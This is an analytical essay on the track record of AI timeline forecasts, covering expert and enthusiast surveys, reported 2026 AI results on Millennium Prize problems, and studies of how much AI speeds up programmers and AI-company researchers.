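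In November 2025, two weeks after publishing the paper, the institute corrected it. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The claim that experts reject the leaders' timelines is probably true, but the correction removes one of the main numbers behind it.

Better support for it came from the survey of April and May 2026, which asked about AGI directly. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters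 also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, though Forecasting Research Institute staff present it almost as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% marks, or about 2057. The same arithmetic gives about a 20% chance by 2039. These estimates are only approximate because they combine medians from different people.

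These dates are decades later than those of company leaders such as Shane Legg, who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. LEAP's definition is demanding, since a single occupation that AI can't handle would delay AGI, and the panel may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does. Neither point could explain more than a small part of a gap of almost thirty years. The panel's record on benchmarks is a reason to move its dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about FrontierMath and still be right that offices will change slowly.

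### Enthusiasts forecasting 2025

A third set of forecasts came from people who mostly expected AGI soon. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast what would happen in AI that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

About 73% of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction. The respondents were self-selected, recruited through X and a newsletter, and held views common among people who work on AI safety. A few were well-known forecasters,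 including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
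| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These respondents did very well on two of the benchmarks. Their forecasts were within a point on FrontierMath, where scores had jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. They were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and a bit too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were good at hacking, but the companies did publish them.

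Most respondents presumably had no access to unreleased models. Their accuracy suggests that forecasting a benchmark one year ahead depends more on following public results closely than on having inside information. It also suggests that the LEAP panel's underestimates weren't inevitable. But this evidence covers only five benchmarks in one year of fast progress.

Within the group, however, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. The similar accuracy makes some sense, because respondents with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, and forecasts clearly above the median would have been closer on Cybench and OSWorld but further off on the other three benchmarks. It also shows why benchmark results can't settle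 the argument about timelines, since two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about what those scores mean for replacing human workers.

The forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. The respondents expected about half of the revenue that the three companies reached, and about three times as much public concern as there was. Some of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an August figure for OpenAI, when the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion and removed some 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year.

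Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels it assigned to its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The weapons question accounted for most of the error, because respondents doubted that a chatbot could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. The outcomes also depended on how OpenAI judged its own models, as well as on the technology.

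Epoch AI relates this to Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines do. The low level of public concern fits that remark. So does the economy, since Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Revenue is an exception, having grown faster than even the enthusiasts expected. Perhaps this is because a company can start paying for AI in an afternoon but needs years to reorganise its work around it.

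## The survey of AI researchers and the mathematics results of 2026

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. No one has asked a wider group of technical experts about AI timelines.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round, the largest, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six major venues the year before, and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views about AI risk had no special reason to open it. Of those whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied, which is fairly good for such a large mailing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 4% for a later survey that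 recruited AI researchers in a similar way.

Grace and colleagues also looked up a sample of the people who hadn't replied. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely as average to respond, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore mostly records what outsiders who understand the technology believe. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't be driving the results, but most of the answers are quick guesses by people with expertise in related subjects.

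### All tasks and all occupations

The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second version is about every occupation rather than every task. Both are about what will be feasible, whether or not companies adopt it.

| | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
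| All tasks, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the 2022 round closed, which presumably explains most of the jump. But researchers' dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

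The gap between the last row and the second is harder to explain. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the researchers put the two events 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in the earlier rounds. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although the question told them to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself. Grace and colleagues note that the occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

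A second framing effect is smaller but easier to isolate, because Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random. They asked half the respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. The wording therefore changed the forecast more than the field's most eventful year did. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

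The published dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and report where the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for 65 years, and one extra respondent on either side would determine which date is reported. Real answers are more spread out, so the effect is milder.

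For these reasons, 2047 is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Changes between survey rounds are more trustworthy, since the wording stayed the same. Forecasts for specific tasks are more useful still, because people can check them. *Through a Glass Darkly*, in Asterisk, compared the 2016 answers on 32 milestones with events up to the time of ChatGPT and judged the overall pace "just right". Later answers have done worse. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, they said 2025, although AI could arguably already do it when they answered.

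### The forecasts for mathematics

One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics without further human input. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this by about 2050, 27 years after the survey. No other task had a later 50% date. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years sooner and write a good machine learning paper eight years sooner.

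AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, the median date had moved four years later, to about 2054, even though OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that year and it was especially good at mathematics. The change may be noise, because only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023, but the researchers had not noticed an acceleration.

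In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel answered the easier question of whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) puts the median expert forecast at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

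A median of 2054 sounds far more sceptical than LEAP's answers, which pass 50% in the late 2030s. Over the first few years, though, the two hardly differ. Assume the same chance of success every year, so that the total reaches 50% after about 30 years. The chance after t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/30)

which is about 7% after three. (The assumption is crude, but it works for the all-tasks question in 2023. A 50% point 24 years away implies 11% after four years, and the researchers gave 10%.)

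| Basis for the estimate | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance matching the survey's 2054 median | 7% | 13% | 31% |
| One Millennium problem solved every 25 years, by anyone | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| LEAP experts' medians, for AI solving or assisting | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Many of LEAP's low forecasters argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and the middle row is based on that rate. The median expert's answers for 2027 and 2030 match it almost exactly. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from people who thought AI would make little difference to mathematics before 2030.

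A few panellists gave low estimates because of how slowly the Clay Institute awards its prizes. It waits at least two years after publication, and the only earlier award took more than seven, so they thought the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

### Three months in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Kahn (2026) covers in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, and the answer is that they can. OpenAI published the solution 21 months after the survey with the 2054 median.

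On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses from the following days. One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote that such a result had seemed like "complete science fiction".

The full Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread, took another six weeks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on November 20. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several programs that check proofs written in the language Lean. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University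 announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

Read strictly, the survey's wording might exclude the Riemann proof, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, but Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies this. Neither dispute matters much for LEAP's question, which required only substantial assistance from AI. On that question, a forecast of 10% by 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81, and Todd's 7% scores 0.86.

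The panel's forecasters had misjudged what AI would be able to do. In eleven weeks, AI solved two Millennium problems and hundreds of lesser ones, too many to attribute to luck, as one might with a single proof.

It helps that the researchers wrote their forecasts down. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that twenty years ago, even the most sceptical academic computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic. He complains that people now respond to each such event by saying that nobody denied it would happen, even if they denied it themselves.

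### Who expected it

The clearest forecast came from inside an AI company. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, and expected it to take a year to a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. He was about right on the date, as the solution appeared two months after the period he gave ended in July 2026, but it came from OpenAI.

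This is also one of the few cases that show how outsiders responded to an insider's statement. LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis as concrete evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The president knew the mathematics and had no commercial interest in the answer, but was much less accurate than Hassabis, whose company had an obvious stake.

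In July 2025, Eric Schmidt forecast world-class AI mathematicians within a year, which was about two months too early if judged by the Navier–Stokes result. He had left Google years before, so his forecast is weak evidence of what employees knew. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 also implied something like these results, though it did not specifically mention mathematics.

OpenAI solved a Millennium problem at least 16 months before it had expected AI to make significant discoveries, so its staff seem to have learned late that such a result was coming. This is not very surprising if employees usually see only a few months further ahead than the public, because a forecast made a year ahead had to rest on judgement about the trend. OpenAI's judgement was too cautious, even about its own models.

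Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus came closer than most surveyed experts on one question. By November 2025, the 230 forecasters answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next one, whenever that happened. Metaculus forecasters were no better on timing. In June 2026, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) still showed a median of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered it and it required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds a delay.

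Hassabis's and Schmidt's forecasts are easy to find now because they were right. This comparison leaves out people who made equally bold forecasts that turned out wrong, so two correct forecasts can't show that insiders are reliable about mathematics in general. Hassabis's forecast deserves more credit than Schmidt's because it was about a specific piece of work at his own company.

### Why trends and intuition both failed

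Benchmarks gave little warning of the 2026 mathematics results, even to people who forecast the benchmarks well. The enthusiasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score to within a point, but a score of 40% on problems with known answers isn't enough to predict when AI will solve an open one. Extrapolating METR's time horizon would have misled them too. If a Millennium problem takes a mathematician ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, the horizon would have to double log2(20,000/16) ≈ 10.3 times from its April 2026 level of 16 hours. At four months per doubling, it would reach 20,000 hours in autumn 2029.

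Part of the trouble is that these measures record how often a model succeeds in a typical attempt. An open problem needs to be solved only once, as long as someone can recognise the solution. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001), a model would score about zero on a benchmark of such problems, but at least one of ten thousand independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Those agents weren't independent, as the formula assumes, because copies of one model share blind spots and can divide up the work. The calculation therefore shows only why a low average score is compatible with a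 great result. The survey's wording made success easier still, because solving any one problem on a long list would count.

More fundamentally, many experts were doubtful because they thought discovering something new was different in kind from solving a problem with a known answer. Todd gives this as one reason for the 7% estimate, along with experts not expecting AI to saturate FrontierMath so fast. LEAP's sceptics argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career and needs new concepts. One panellist added that reinforcement learning needs problems with a reward attached, and that nobody had shown how to supply these beyond the level of human experts.

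That view was reasonable in 2025, but it has a weakness, at least for mathematics. The known answer in a benchmark is used only to mark the attempt, and a proof checker can mark a proof of something nobody has proved before. Training can therefore continue to reward correct proofs beyond what humans already know.

The discoveries also used more old techniques than the sceptics had assumed. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a different kind of object from another field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A panellist had written in 2025 that AI could apply known techniques and get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. The panellist was right about the known techniques but underestimated how far a system can get if it knows nearly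 every technique in the literature and tries them in unlikely places.

The Riemann proof may be different. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain a deep new concept. Or the sceptics may have been right that a proof short enough for a person to find would need one, but failed to consider that a machine could find a longer proof without one.

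Researchers may also overrate the difficulty of work that resembles their own, because people know the hard parts of their own work in detail and tend to know less about other people's jobs. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

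The survey got the order of the tasks wrong as well as the pace, so moving all its dates earlier by the same amount wouldn't fix it. AI solved the unsolved problems within three years of the 2023 survey, but apparently still can't wire a house. A better correction would move a task's date earlier by an amount that depends on how easily a computer can check the result. AI research is somewhere in between, because a computer can immediately measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but can't easily tell whether an experiment was worth running.

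## Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work

Employees of AI companies who expect steep progress soon often cite how much AI speeds up their own work. They say that tasks that used to take a week now take an afternoon, and that better AI should arrive sooner if the people building it work several times as fast. Outsiders can't observe this work directly, but the best experiment on whether people in general judge such speed-ups accurately suggests that they don't.

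### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours on average.

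METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment prevented programmers from saving the easy tasks for AI. They had also defined the tasks in advance, so nobody could seem more productive by splitting one job into two.

The programmers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The outside experts METR asked for predictions were further off. Economists expected a 39% cut, and machine learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, expected 38%.

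The programmers thought they took 20% less time with AI, which would make them 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% longer, which made them 1/1.19 = 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5. If someone who reports working twice as fast today is wrong by the same factor, the true figure is about 1.3.

There are good reasons not to apply that correction mechanically. The models are long obsolete, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. Anthropic's staff have had much more practice. But the misjudgement may depend less on the tools of early 2025 than the slowdown does. The programmers had done similar tasks with and without AI within a few months, and still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

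### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval, 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

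METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to risk being randomly assigned to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

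Withholding a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine one-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 29 hours without AI and 11 with it, so AI makes the programmer 2.6 times as fast overall. If the programmer withholds the long task, the experiment would show no speed-up.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Those who ran several AI agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that newer models do speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The refusals show that programmers value AI highly, but not that their view is accurate, since programmers in the first trial had mistakenly believed that AI sped them up.

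### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has often surveyed its employees about how AI affects their work. In a 2025 survey, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive. Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, later gave higher figures. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, heavy users' median estimate was that they were twice as productive. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), gave the same median, with individual answers from 1.3 to 8 times.

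| Survey | Who answered | Self-reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 staff survey | 132 people | About 1.5 times |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 people | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median about 4 times |

The estimate rose from 2 to 4 within weeks, but the model, the sample and the question all changed. The March poll asked how much output people produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the wording.

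The condition about projects matters because AI changes what people choose to do. In the 2025 survey, 27% of what staff did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting the job as four years saved greatly exaggerates what Anthropic gained.

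A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) tried to separate how much AI speeds up work from how much it increases the work's value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about the increase in value in three different ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the project hardly needed one.

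Even the lower figures may be inflated. METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the finished work in two cases, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. That could be good calibration or an excessive reaction to their own finding. (Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards people with strong views on AI.)

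### METR's criticism of the February survey

Anthropic also used the survey of 16 people in its February 2026 risk report, as the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

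METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, lists several problems with the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

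Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but following up on only the inconvenient answers can still bias a result.

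METR concluded that the survey gave "little evidence" about the level of risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely, for instance by doing all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but published no objection and removed nothing from it.

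Here the bias was probably towards understating AI, whereas people in the trial overstated how much it helped them. Insiders can err in either direction, depending on what the question is for. An employee may enjoy reporting a big personal productivity gain, but may hesitate to give an answer that would place the company's model in a higher risk category.

### Why free coding at most doubles some people's speed

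Suppose all the reports of faster coding are accurate. A researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI makes coding 8 times as fast, so the 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5. The week's work now takes 22.5 hours, and the researcher is 40/22.5 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, and the researcher would be twice as fast.

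More generally, if coding takes a share c of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Coding twice as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |

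Honest people may report such large gains because they notice the hours that AI has transformed and forget the ones it hasn't changed. The limit on the overall speedup rises if AI also helps with the rest of the job. If AI made the other half of the week's work 1.3 times as fast, instant coding would make the researcher 2.6 times as fast overall, instead of 2. But faster coding can also create a new bottleneck. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

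### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The same article elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but the choice of early year makes little difference because output was flat until the end of 2024.

The calculation above also doesn't by itself explain an eightfold increase in code. If a researcher needed code and other work in fixed proportions, getting the code for free would let them do twice as much of both, and they would have no use for more code than that. So either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, perhaps by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code has little value.

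Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what follows if researchers divide their time sensibly. In the simplest version, research output is

(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With β at one half, that is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa then varied how easily code can stand in for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more of either is useless without more of the other, while at high values one can readily replace the other.

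| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster an hour of coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, the extra code adds less. But people would have written that much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them more time for other work. Kwa points out that the near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence that occurs when output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

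The estimated uplift is much more sensitive to β, the share of work that was coding before AI. Kwa based β on asking people what seemed reasonable. The uplift is exactly 2 if coding was a third of the work and 4.3 if it was 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

The eightfold figure also counts all lines equally, regardless of quality. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, ten of the programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 turns eightfold into 4.4-fold, which lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late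 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then rose to 8 times the baseline in mid-2026.

Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa trusts one number too much. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7 times, and the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 relies heavily on the assumption that people write code only when it is the best use of their time, though Kwa concedes that writing code with AI is fun. An uplift somewhat below 2.5 seems more likely than one above it, unless AI was also helping a lot with the other half of the job.

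An uplift of 2.5 or even 2.8 wouldn't contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. On one rough formula that Kwa borrows from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, overall speed rises with the 0.55th power of researcher uplift, so 2.8 times becomes about 1.8. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. (METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October includes causes other than AI.)

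### More code than finished software

Two studies from outside the AI companies examined what happened to the extra code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product.

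| What they counted | With all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

They also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, since each release might contain more than it used to. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which is most of what Anthropic's researchers write.

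Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage. Kwa had ruled out anything below 0.5 for Anthropic. In Kwa's equations, a value of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times as fast per hour, which is implausible. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, since Demirer and colleagues studied the steps in shipping software and Kwa considered the parts of a researcher's job. But if bottlenecks at Anthropic are nearly as tight as on GitHub, the most likely explanation for the eightfold figure is that much of the code does little for research.

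*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 programmers active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The paper compares AI users with colleagues in the same months and attributes a 46% increase to AI. Two alternative methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

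The staff don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into small pieces, because the typical pull request got bigger. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to most of the rest. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, but He and colleagues could not measure how much the added code was worth.

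Their results also help explain METR's first trial. AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. METR's programmers worked on large, old projects with strict standards, where AI seems to help least. AI companies' research code is mostly newer, which is a reason to expect larger gains there.

### Trusting the trend more than the number

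Self-reports are more useful for tracking change. If people overrate their uplift by the same factor every year, the error cancels when one year's answer is divided by another's. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. If the error was constant, the multiplier grew by a factor of about 1.5 from 2025 to 2026. METR's second trial and the pull request data also suggest an increase, so AI was very probably helping programmers more in 2026 than a year before.

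The error may not be constant, though. People may overrate AI more as it becomes easier to produce impressive things that nobody needed. Respondents also gave the 2025 figure from memory, for a period when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed programmers down. The trial involved different programmers doing different work, but hindsight doesn't seem to have made the respondents much more cautious.

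Forecasts depend on the size of the uplift as well as its direction. The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one. If the true uplift is 1.3 rather than the reported 2, that quantity is 0.3 rather than 1, and it takes more than one and a half extra doublings to reach any given level. An employee can therefore be right that AI is helping more every month and still expect automated research much too early.

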